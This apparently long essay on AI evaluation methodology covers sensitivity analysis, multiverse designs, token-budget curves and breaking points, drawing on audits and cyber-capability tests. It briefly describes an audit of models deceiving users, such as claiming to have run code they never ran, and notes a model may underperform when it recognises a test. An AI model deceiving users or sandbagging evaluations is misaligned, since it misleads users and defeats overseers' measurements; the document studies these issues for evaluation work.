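Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the inputs, κ is a constant, and each θ measures how strongly the answer depends on one input. A θ of zero means that the model ignores the input. If the tester multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, and r is the new answer divided by the old one, then

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

Each perturbation gives one equation, and there are three unknowns, so the tester needs at least three perturbations that give independent equations. A larger version of a perturbation already in the set does not add an independent equation.

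Changing each input separately meets this requirement, so the theorem supports a list of single changes. A joint change on its own can be less informative. If the tester doubles both the distance and the ruler's scale and the answer doubles, the model may have used either one and ignored the other. The formula also rules out interactions on a logarithmic scale, which are what advocates of joint shocks worry about. One of the models that Khanbayov and colleagues tested didn't fit the formula.

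### Dividing up the variation

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in a result comes from each assumption when all of them vary. The evaluator first gives every setting a probability. Let Y be the result, Xᵢ the setting of assumption i, and X₋ᵢ the settings of all the others. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, the evaluator fixes assumption i at one setting, averages the result over everything else, and repeats this for each setting. The index compares the variance of these averages with the total variance. The total index is

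Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

For the total index Tᵢ, the evaluator fixes all the other assumptions, measures how much the result still varies as assumption i changes, and averages that variation over the settings of the others. This index includes every interaction that involves assumption i. If the assumptions vary independently, the difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ comes from those interactions.

In the scanner example, suppose all four combinations are equally likely. The mean score is 30 and the variance is 300. The average is 20 with the old scaffold and 40 with the new one, and the variance of these two averages is 100, so the scaffold's first-order index is one third. The token budget's first-order index is also one third, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining third of the variance. Each factor's total index includes the interaction, so it is two thirds.

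The scaffold's first-order index isn't zero, even though the new scaffold had no effect at the baseline. The index averages over both token budgets, while a single shock uses only the baseline budget. A Sobol index therefore doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, though it does depend on the probabilities someone assigns to the settings.

A statistical model can also divide variation, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, demonstrate with 22 language models and three benchmarks. This is the NIST publication, AI 800-3, that distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. It uses generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the chance that AI model m answers question q correctly follows

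log(p / (1 − p)) = abilityₘ + u_q

where u_q reflects how easy the question is. The analyst treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population and estimates how widely u_q varies.

The variance then splits into a part between questions, because some are harder than others, and a part within questions, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In a NIST example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task, and more from repeated runs on the logic task.

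An evaluator could add terms for the judge, the scaffold and their interaction, and estimate everything together. The method requires more assumptions than simple averages do, including one about how difficulty varies across questions. It also needs enough examples of whatever it treats as random, so two or three judges would give only a rough idea of how much judges vary in general.

### Running every defensible combination

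Multiverse analysis avoids most of this modelling by calculating the result under every combination of a declared set of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for each remaining combination.

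They applied this to a published finding that news outlets write more about China in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, including which words counted as a mention of China, the minimum number of articles per outlet and which statistical model to use, giving 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in every case, though some of the intervals included zero. Linde and colleagues also recommend reporting combinations in which the computation fails, since published papers usually leave these out. An AI evaluator could do the same with setups in which a scaffold crashes or a judge returns no verdict.

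A specification curve displays the results of such an analysis. Each specification is one combination of choices. The researcher calculates an estimate and an interval for each, then plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A grid beneath the plot marks which options each specification used. If the marks for one judge cluster at the low end, for example, that judge is associated with low scores. A full specification curve analysis also tests all the specifications together, typically by resampling data in which the effect is absent and checking how often a similar curve appears by chance.

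### Three systems and three judges

In August 2026, researchers at Microsoft used a multiverse analysis to check a safety audit of whether GPT-5.5 deceives its users. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds and runs an audit from a written record of the evaluator's choices. The researchers counted the model as deceptive if it misled someone about something that mattered to them, whether or not it intended to, for example by claiming to have run code that it never ran.

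Another model, Grok-4.3, played the user in 120 conversations. GPT-5.5 also judged each conversation against ten criteria. A conversation counted as compliant only if it met every criterion that applied. The baseline compliance rate was 82%. Judging the same transcripts five more times gave 81 to 83%, and three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios gave 82 to 87%.

Several single changes had effects outside this range. On the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 as judge gave 80% and Grok-4.3 gave 95%. The rate rose above 90% either when GPT-5.5 played the user or when the judge needed unambiguous evidence to find a violation. A good list of single shocks would have revealed all of these effects.

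The effect of combining changes can sometimes be predicted from their separate effects. The scenarios put four kinds of pressure on the model, such as a user who states something false, and the rates for these ranged from 77% to 87%. With a looser standard of evidence, which alone lowered the overall rate to about 80%, they ranged from 73% to 90%. The 73% is close to the 75% that the two separate drops would predict. Each kind of pressure had only 30 conversations, so changing one verdict moves its rate by more than three points.

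The case for changing several assumptions at once is much stronger when comparing several systems. Fogliato and colleagues ran the same scenarios with three systems and had each of the three judges score all the transcripts.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok-4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

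No ranking held across all three judges. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 18 points when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but trailed it by 17 when Opus 4.7 was the judge. With Grok-4.3 as the judge, the systems were so close that their order may be due to chance.

Someone who audited only GPT-5.5 and tried Opus 4.7 as a second judge would have seen a seemingly harmless change of two points. Changing only the system, from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7, lowers the rate by 18 points, but changing both the system and the judge raises it by 15. The interaction is 97 − 80 − 64 + 82 = 35 points. It is between the judge, which is an assumption about the test, and the system being audited, rather than between two assumptions, but anyone who uses the audit to choose a system needs to know about it.

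Earlier research found that some judges favour their own outputs, which may explain part of the pattern. The judges' thresholds also differed widely. Of the 360 transcripts, GPT-5.5 flagged 125, Opus 4.7 flagged 68 and Grok-4.3 flagged 11. As in Yorke's experiment, judges with similar totals flagged different transcripts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were only two points apart on the baseline transcripts, but of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only ten. We can't tell from this comparison which judge is right.

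The scoring rule shows how two assumptions about the test can interact. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation of each criterion with probability α, and its errors are independent. With k applicable criteria, a faultless conversation fails with probability

1 − (1 − α)^k

With five criteria and an error rate of 1%, 4.9% of faultless conversations fail. Doubling either the number of criteria or the error rate raises this to about 9.6%, and doubling both raises it to 18.3%. The increases from doubling each one separately add up to 9.4 percentage points, but doubling both adds 13.4. The researchers point out that real errors may not be independent, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

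How much the setup affects the results also depends on the subject of the audit. In an audit of how systems respond to people in crisis, changing the way the test prompted the system shifted the result by more than 30 points. In an audit of whether systems infer sensitive facts about people, none of the alternatives the researchers compared moved the overall rate by more than about six points.

### What an average can hide

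A study can test many combinations and still hide the interactions if it reports only an average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports on 60,112 scored answers from six models available in February 2026. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusal of requests, and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user's opinions).

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer. The third, map-reduce, divided the question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. The first two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), from 75.9% to 68.6%.

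This average combines very different effects. Map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points on the benchmark about misconceptions and raised it by 8.4 on the one about refusals. The average change on sycophancy was only 0.4 points because the models' scores moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Answers that resist sycophancy, direct | With map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
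| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, is missing because its provider served a different version for these questions. A company that used Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would have lost about a third of the non-sycophantic answers, while the average suggested no change.

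The division of variance is misleading in a similar way. The choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in the answers' scores, or about 3.3% when all its interactions with models and benchmarks are included. These shares are small because individual answers either pass or fail, and about 77% of the variance lies between answers within the same combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Effects can still be large in particular cases. For example, DeepSeek's score on the misconceptions benchmark varied by 47.5 points across the four ways of answering.

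Gringras also found that map-reduce combined more than one shock. Three of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and when the scaffold divided a question, it usually left out the answer options, so the copies of the model working on the parts were in effect answering open-ended questions. When Gringras restored the options in a further experiment on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Evaluators who believe they are changing one assumption may therefore be changing two, so they need to check what the model actually receives.

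Another part of the study asks whether a safety score averaged over benchmarks and scaffolds is a reliable way to compare models. Gringras estimated a generalisability coefficient, G, which comes from the theory of psychological and educational tests:

G = variance from lasting differences between models / (that variance + error variance)

The error variance arises because models react differently to particular benchmarks and scaffolds. If G is near 1, another set of benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind should rank the models similarly, while a G near 0 means the ranking reflects the particular set used. The estimate of G was 0.251. Lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and G implies an error standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

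The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite score could be almost worthless or quite dependable. The calculation included only five models, and thousands more answers from the same five would do little to narrow the interval. The estimate also depends on which data are included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 if the faulty records stay in. The study therefore fails to establish that this score is reliable, though it doesn't prove that composite safety scores in general are unreliable. Gringras reasonably argues that nobody should base a release decision on this score alone. A score for a single property, such as bias, might be more reliable than one that combines four.

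### Cost and fractional designs

Testing every combination of k shocks takes 2^k setups, which quickly becomes impractical when each run is a long agent task. But some shocks require little extra work. Fogliato and colleagues could change the judge without holding any new conversations, and an evaluator can try different rules for unreadable answers on stored data.

For shocks that do require new runs, engineers and agricultural researchers have long used fractional designs, which test a chosen subset of the combinations. Suppose there are three shocks, each coded +1 when on and −1 when off. Of the eight combinations, the evaluator runs only the four whose three numbers multiply to +1. Each shock is on in two runs and off in the other two, so the evaluator can still estimate its average effect. But the estimate for the third shock combines its effect with the interaction between the first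 two, and no analysis of these four runs can separate them.

Larger fractions avoid this confusion. With five shocks, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate all five single effects and all ten pairwise interactions. With ten shocks, 128 of the 1,024 are enough. These estimates are correct only if interactions among three or more shocks are negligible, which may be false for agents. For example, a scanner might help only if the model has both enough tokens and a prompt that explains how to use it. The five-shock design also leaves no spare runs for measuring the noise floor, so the evaluator would need to repeat some.

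Another option is to run the baseline, each shock alone and each pair of shocks. With six shocks this takes 22setups, compared with 64 for the full design. With ten shocks it takes 56. This option is easy to explain and keeps the baseline as the reference point. But each interaction is estimated from only four scores, while a fractional design uses all its runs for every estimate.

Linde and colleagues mention drawing combinations at random when there are too many to run, and recommend a small multiverse of the most important ones. The least expensive way to answer the cost objection is to add one row to a list of single shocks, in which the evaluator applies all the adverse changes together. In the invented report, that row would replace the untested 52% with a measured score. Readers could then see whether the combined changes produced a surprise, though not which pair of shocks was responsible.

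### Choosing the options and their weights

A large multiverse can look more thorough than it is. Gringras drew a specification curve with 18 specifications, which combined three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for unreadable answers. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18. The benchmark sets were all four benchmarks, all except sycophancy, and all except refusals. Every specification therefore included the benchmark with the largest loss, and the only benchmarks left out were those where map-reduce had little effect or helped. The sets of models were a more demanding check, because they left out the two models that lost the most. But none of the specifications gave the answer options back to the copies, the change that removed much of the loss for four models.

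Specification curves can also miss plain errors. In a side test of existing agent frameworks, Gringras's scoring program sometimes counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Two frameworks appeared to be 48 points apart, but correcting the error reduced the gap to 15. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw answers, not from the curve.

Fogliato and colleagues accept that a multiverse is only as informative as the alternatives it includes. Linde and colleagues say that choosing the important combinations gives researchers another opportunity to influence the result, so they want researchers to register the choice in advance. Registration makes selective reporting harder, but a registered multiverse will still omit any option that nobody thought of, as will a short list of single shocks.

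Weights cause a separate problem. When researchers say that a result holds in 91% of specifications, they count each specification equally, although some may be far more sensible than others. Adding several near-copies of a favourable option would raise the percentage without any new evidence. The average in Gringras's study also depends on weights, because benchmarks with more questions count for more. Weighting the benchmarks equally would shrink the loss caused by map-reduce from 7.3 points to just under five.

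Even the mix of subjects within a test acts as a set of weights, so it can decide which model comes out ahead. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection that sorts questions from 54 benchmarks by subject. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sport.

Evaluators can deal with this by avoiding a summary that needs weights. Fogliato and colleagues don't treat their judges as a random sample of possible judges, so they report individual results and ranges without estimating how much judges vary in general. They suggest comparing the difference between two systems with the change that reasonable alternatives cause. If changing the judge moves the scores by 15 points, a five-point lead shouldn't decide which system a company deploys. This rule is sensible, but it still depends on which judges count as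 reasonable. If a decision requires an average, the evaluator can base the weights on the intended use, such as the share of each type of question customers ask, and show the result under one or two other weightings.

All of these designs compare a few chosen settings. An evaluator who ran the four combinations in the scanner example would know that the model succeeds far more often with six million tokens than with two million, but not how often it would succeed with three million.

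## The case for reporting curves and breaking points

A baseline score and a shocked score are two points, and many curves can pass through them. In the scanner example, the score might climb steadily from 20% to 60% as the budget grows from two to six million tokens. Or it might stay at 20% until the model has enough tokens to read the scanner's output, and then jump. Some researchers would therefore test a range of budgets and publish the whole curve. The curve also shows the breaking point, the budget at which the conclusion reverses.

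### Jumps between and beyond two points

Suppose an evaluator claims that a model solves fewer than 25% of a set of intrusion tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Token budget | Multiple of the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 12% |
| 4 million | 2 | 12% |
| 10 million | 5 | 13% |
| 20 million | 10 | 41% |
| 40 million | 20 | 43% |

If the standard shock doubles the budget, the score doesn't change and the claim looks safe. A fivefold shock adds one point, which could be noise. Only the tenfold shock reverses the claim, and an evaluator who ran just that one wouldn't know at what budget the change happens. A straight line from 12% to 41%, with the budget on a log scale, would cross 25% at under six million tokens, but the claim still holds at ten million.

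Jumps like this occur when a solution has a minimum length. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) measures a single agent's accuracy under different output limits. Accuracy stays near zero below the length a solution needs, rises sharply around that length and then levels off. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports a similar break in a Gemini model, which went from perfect plans to complete failure, apparently when the search no longer fitted within its output limit. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, so a 100-step plan took roughly 4,700.

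Scores on a whole set of tasks usually rise more smoothly. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains how this can happen even though the success rate on each task rises over a narrow range of tokens. In a simplified version, task i needs Tᵢ tokens, and the score at budget B is the share of tasks with Tᵢ ≤ B. If ten tasks in a hundred need one to two million tokens, another ten need two to four million, and another ten need four to eight million, each doubling adds ten points. If 28 tasks all need about 15 million, the score jumps as it does in the table.

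A smooth aggregate curve therefore doesn't show that performance on any particular task changes smoothly. Someone who wants to know whether a model can complete a specific attack needs the curve for that attack, which may be close to a step function.

### What larger token budgets revealed

Most of the evidence on token budgets comes from the British AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported on private cyber tests they ran with much higher limits than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Both condensed the record of earlier work so long runs could continue within the model's limited context.

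Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. A standard shock that doubled the budget would raise that model's score to about 10% but would not show whether the score would keep rising to 30%. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

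*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau.

The pattern outside cybersecurity is less uniform. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback after each answer on whether it was right and five without. They compared scores at a larger budget with scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use, or the top of the range where that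 varies.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real programming problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
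| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues find small gains for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro because they start from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, after most of the rise has already happened. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, starts from one million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks. A reader who saw only one of these comparisons could conclude that extra tokens help a great deal with programming, or hardly at all, while the full curve shows at which token budgets they help.

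### Is a flat curve really flat?

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or the judge or scaffold may be unsuitable.

Yet HealthBench scores are flat for only one way of using the tokens. Dividing the same total among ten separate attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. A user benefits only if someone can pick out the good answer.

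How McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves also affects the shape. A run keeps its best result, so the curve can never fall, even if the model finds a good answer and then makes it worse. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, most strongly on HealthBench.

They treat a curve as level if its slope at the largest budget is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens:

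slope = [score(B) − score(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as a plateau only if the score rises by less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 runs, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and the curve counts as still rising. A "plateau" on FrontierMath therefore means that no run first succeeded in the second half, which could easily be luck.

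Other researchers have found clearer limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that longer runs eventually stopped helping. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but more and more slowly, until starting over was a better use of tokens than continuing the same attempt. Extending AISI's straight line beyond the budgets it tested would therefore be risky.

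A model that hits its token limit may have failed for another reason. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. An evaluator who saw only the 81% figure would have blamed the budget and probably been wrong.

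### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time that tasks take skilled humans with the fewest tokens that any AI agent needed to solve them. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relation was roughly

tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ

where c is a constant and b is between 0.7 and 1.0. AISI says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The last step looks too steep for the formula. With b = 1, a 40-hour task needs 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which gives a billion only if the one-hour task already needs 25 million.

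A cap of B tokens excludes every task that takes a human longer than (B/c)^(1/b), because attempts at those tasks end early whatever the model's ability. The clearest example is the 32-step company attack that AISI calls The Last Ones. It would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

On its cyber tasks, AISI estimated the best models' 80% time horizon at about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. According to the formula, a cap 20 times as large allows tasks 20 to 72 times as long, depending on b. The measured horizon grew only sevenfold, so the token cap was probably not the only limit on the models.

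Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against attributing all growth in token use to models using more tokens for the same work, since they also complete larger tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the most useful token budget has grown over time, though the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A token cap can therefore become outdated.

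AISI wants evaluators to report capability as a function of the tokens allowed. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The curve also helps readers tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. AISI still uses a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens to compare time horizons, because it found that without the cap, models succeed so often on its short tasks that nobody can calculate a horizon.

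A curve isn't always necessary. In a July note on measures of ability, METR (2026) considers a single score sufficient when extra spending hardly changes it. But an evaluator has to test more than one budget to learn whether extra spending changes the score.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

Few readers of a report want a full curve for every assumption. Most want to know how wrong an assumption would have to be before they should change their minds. An evaluator can answer this by starting from the conclusion. If f(d) is the score after moving an assumption by a distance d in the adverse direction, and the claim is that the score stays below L, then the breaking point is

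d* = the smallest plausible d for which f(d) ≥ L

For token budgets, METR's note describes the same quantity as the least expenditure needed to reach a chosen score.

In the invented table, the claim of "fewer than 25%" breaks between 10 and 20 million tokens. The evaluator can next test 14 million, which is about halfway on a log scale. If the score there is still below 25%, the breaking point lies between 14 and 20 million, or seven to ten times the baseline. Each further test halves the remaining range, as long as the score never falls as the budget grows.

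Noise limits how precisely the search can locate the breaking point. With 200 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% interval of about six points either way. This hardly matters if the score jumps from 13% to 41%. But if it rises by only five points per doubling, the interval covers more than one doubling in each direction, so the report should give a range for the breaking point.

The reader then has to judge whether the distance is large. Even ten times the baseline can be inexpensive to reach. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At similar prices, a claim that breaks at 20 million tokens would do little to reassure a company worried about criminals.

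Bank supervisors call this kind of backward search a reverse stress test. The European Central Bank (2026) published the results of one covering 110 euro area banks on July 31. An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates the losses. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that this exercise set the loss in advance and had each bank find a scenario that would cause it. The loss was a fall of at least three percentage points in the bank's CET1 ratio, which is its highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets.

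Each bank designed a geopolitical crisis, estimated its effect on items such as loan losses and interest income, and described how it would respond. Banks could not assume new government support. Their scenarios included wars, broken supply chains, sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. No single ECB scenario could have covered all the weaknesses the banks explored.

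Some banks needed much larger economic shocks than others to lose the required amount of capital. According to the ECB, a bank that needs an implausibly severe scenario may have little risk, or its models may not respond enough to bad news. AI test results can be ambiguous in the same way. If a model's score doesn't change when the token budget rises tenfold, the result may be robust, or a limit on turns may have ended every run before it could use the extra tokens. An evaluator should check how many tokens the runs used before reporting a distant breaking point.

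The ECB's exercise is only a partial model for AI evaluators. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, not the smallest shock that would cause the required loss. It based that loss on past crises rather than setting it at the point where a bank would fail. An evaluator who copied the method exactly would get a useful account of how a conclusion might fail, but no measure of how far the conclusion is from failing that could be compared across reports.

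### When rare failures become likely

The number of times people use a system is also an assumption, and it can reverse a conclusion without any change in the system. As with the judge's errors in the Microsoft audit, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tasks, each with failure rate p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one failure |
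|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

At a failure rate of one in a thousand, the claim "a failure is unlikely" stops being true at 693 tasks, where the chance of at least one failure passes 50%. A small firm might take a year to run that many tasks, while a large one might take a morning. The same calculation applies to an attacker whose attempts succeed at that rate, provided that failed attempts take little money or effort and don't alert the victim.

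These differences are hard to see in scores near 100%. METR's note mentions counting "nines of reliability", given by −log₁₀(1 − s) for a success rate s. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Their scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the second system fails a tenth as often.

Ordinary tests are too small to measure low failure rates. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 independent runs can only say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, a system would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 tasks. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

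Real failures often have a common cause. Suppose a faulty tool makes every task fail on one day in a thousand, and nothing fails on other days. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of any failure among 1,000 tasks on a given day is only 0.1%, compared with 63% if tasks failed independently. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, because all 1,000 tasks fail on the bad day. If instead the chance of failure varies from day to day and tasks on the same day are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one failure is still never higher than it would be if every day had the average rate.

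That can make correlated failures look less dangerous than they are. A company may be able to correct one mistake a day, but not a thousand at once. A test run on a single ordinary day would also miss the faulty tool, however many tasks it included. Evaluators learn more about such failures by testing on many days and under different conditions than by adding runs under the same conditions.

Correlation is an even bigger problem when harm requires several safeguards to fail together. If two checks each miss one attack in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same attack only one time in a million. If they always miss the same attacks, the second check adds nothing and one attack in a thousand still gets through.

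### Breaking points for everything, and other objections

The definition includes the word "plausible" because almost any claim will fail under extreme enough conditions, such as a budget of a billion tokens or a judge who approves every answer. The evaluator should set the limits of the search in advance, give reasons for them, and report "no reversal up to 100 million tokens" if that is the result. People will dispute the limits, but that is more useful than disputing whether a twofold or threefold shock is standard, because each reader can compare the breaking point with their own limit.

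Distance is also hard to define for many assumptions. Tokens have a natural scale, but there is nothing halfway between two judges or two scaffolds. For these, an evaluator can list the alternatives that reverse the conclusion, which is much the same as reporting single shocks. There is also no obvious way to tell whether tripling the token budget is a larger shock than replacing the judge. A report should therefore give a separate breaking point for each assumption, without trying to name the smallest one overall.

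A more practical objection is that curves are expensive to produce, but they don't have to require separate runs at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each long run first succeeded, which let them calculate the score at every smaller budget. METR points out that these scores match those from separate runs only if the agent would behave the same way under each limit. An agent that knows it has a small budget may choose a quicker plan, so an evaluator should check a few points with separate runs.

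Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation of 107 tasks, with five runs each and up to 50 million tokens per run. At the $10 average from AISI's March tests, those 535 runs would cost a little over $5,000 per model. They found that 20 runs stopped at one million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But the short runs can't replace the long ones, because newer models solve new tasks that are hard to predict from limited data.

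Evaluators can save money by stopping once an estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents software that does this, and in trials the software avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs. Those trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, not long cyberattacks, and evaluators who plan fewer repeats can save less. The software also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result in a safety test.

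A valid objection to reporting only curves is that each one varies a single assumption, so it can hide how assumptions interact. In the scanner example, the curve for the old scaffold might stay at 20% at every budget and conceal the interaction between scaffold and budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives a small real example with 15 difficult programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, generating several answers and keeping the best solved 80% of the tasks, while improving one answer step by step solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the first method solved 78% and the second 93%. The better method depended on the budget, which neither curve alone would have shown.

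Evaluators can deal with this by drawing a curve for each of two or three important setups. McFadyen and colleagues did this with and without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. Drawing a curve for every combination would take as much work as a full multiverse, so evaluators still have to choose which setups matter. Each curve also depends on the model doing its best at every budget, which it may not do if it can tell that it is being tested.

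## The case that a fixed report cannot follow a system that reacts

Lists of shocks, multiverses and curves all assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same while the evaluator changes something. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, where the answer to one question has no effect on the next. But an agent acts, sees what happened and acts again. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent's output as a trajectory of decisions, tool calls and changes to its environment, and a change early in a trajectory can alter everything after it. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that many existing practices don't suit systems that act over time and interact with users and environments.

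People who hold this view worry that small errors can compound over a long task and that a system can behave differently when it recognises a test. They also worry that agents can influence one another or their users, which a test of one agent on its own won't show.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is rⁿ.

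| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |

If a shock lowers an agent's reliability from 99% to 98% per step, its success rate falls by about nine points on a ten-step task and from 37% to 13% on a 100-step task. On a 500-step task, the shock would appear to have almost no effect, because the agent nearly always failed even without it. An evaluator therefore can't measure the drop on short tasks and assume the same drop on long ones.

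Most agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, and this changes the arithmetic completely. Let p be the chance that an agent goes off track at any step, and c the chance that an agent which is off track gets back on at the next one. If the task succeeds whenever the agent finishes on track, the chance of success is

c/(p + c) + p/(p + c) × (1 − p − c)ⁿ

With no recovery, c is zero and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. With c = 0.2, an agent needs five steps on average to recover from a mistake. Its success rate on long tasks then levels off at about 95% if it errs on 1% of steps and 91% if it errs on 2%, so doubling the error rate lowers success by about four points.

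Recovery depends on a budget for extra steps and tokens, and on tools that report errors clearly. If a shock left reliability at 98% per step but prevented all recovery, the success rate on 100 steps would fall from 91% to 13%. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, cannot be undone, and these still compound however well the agent corrects the rest.

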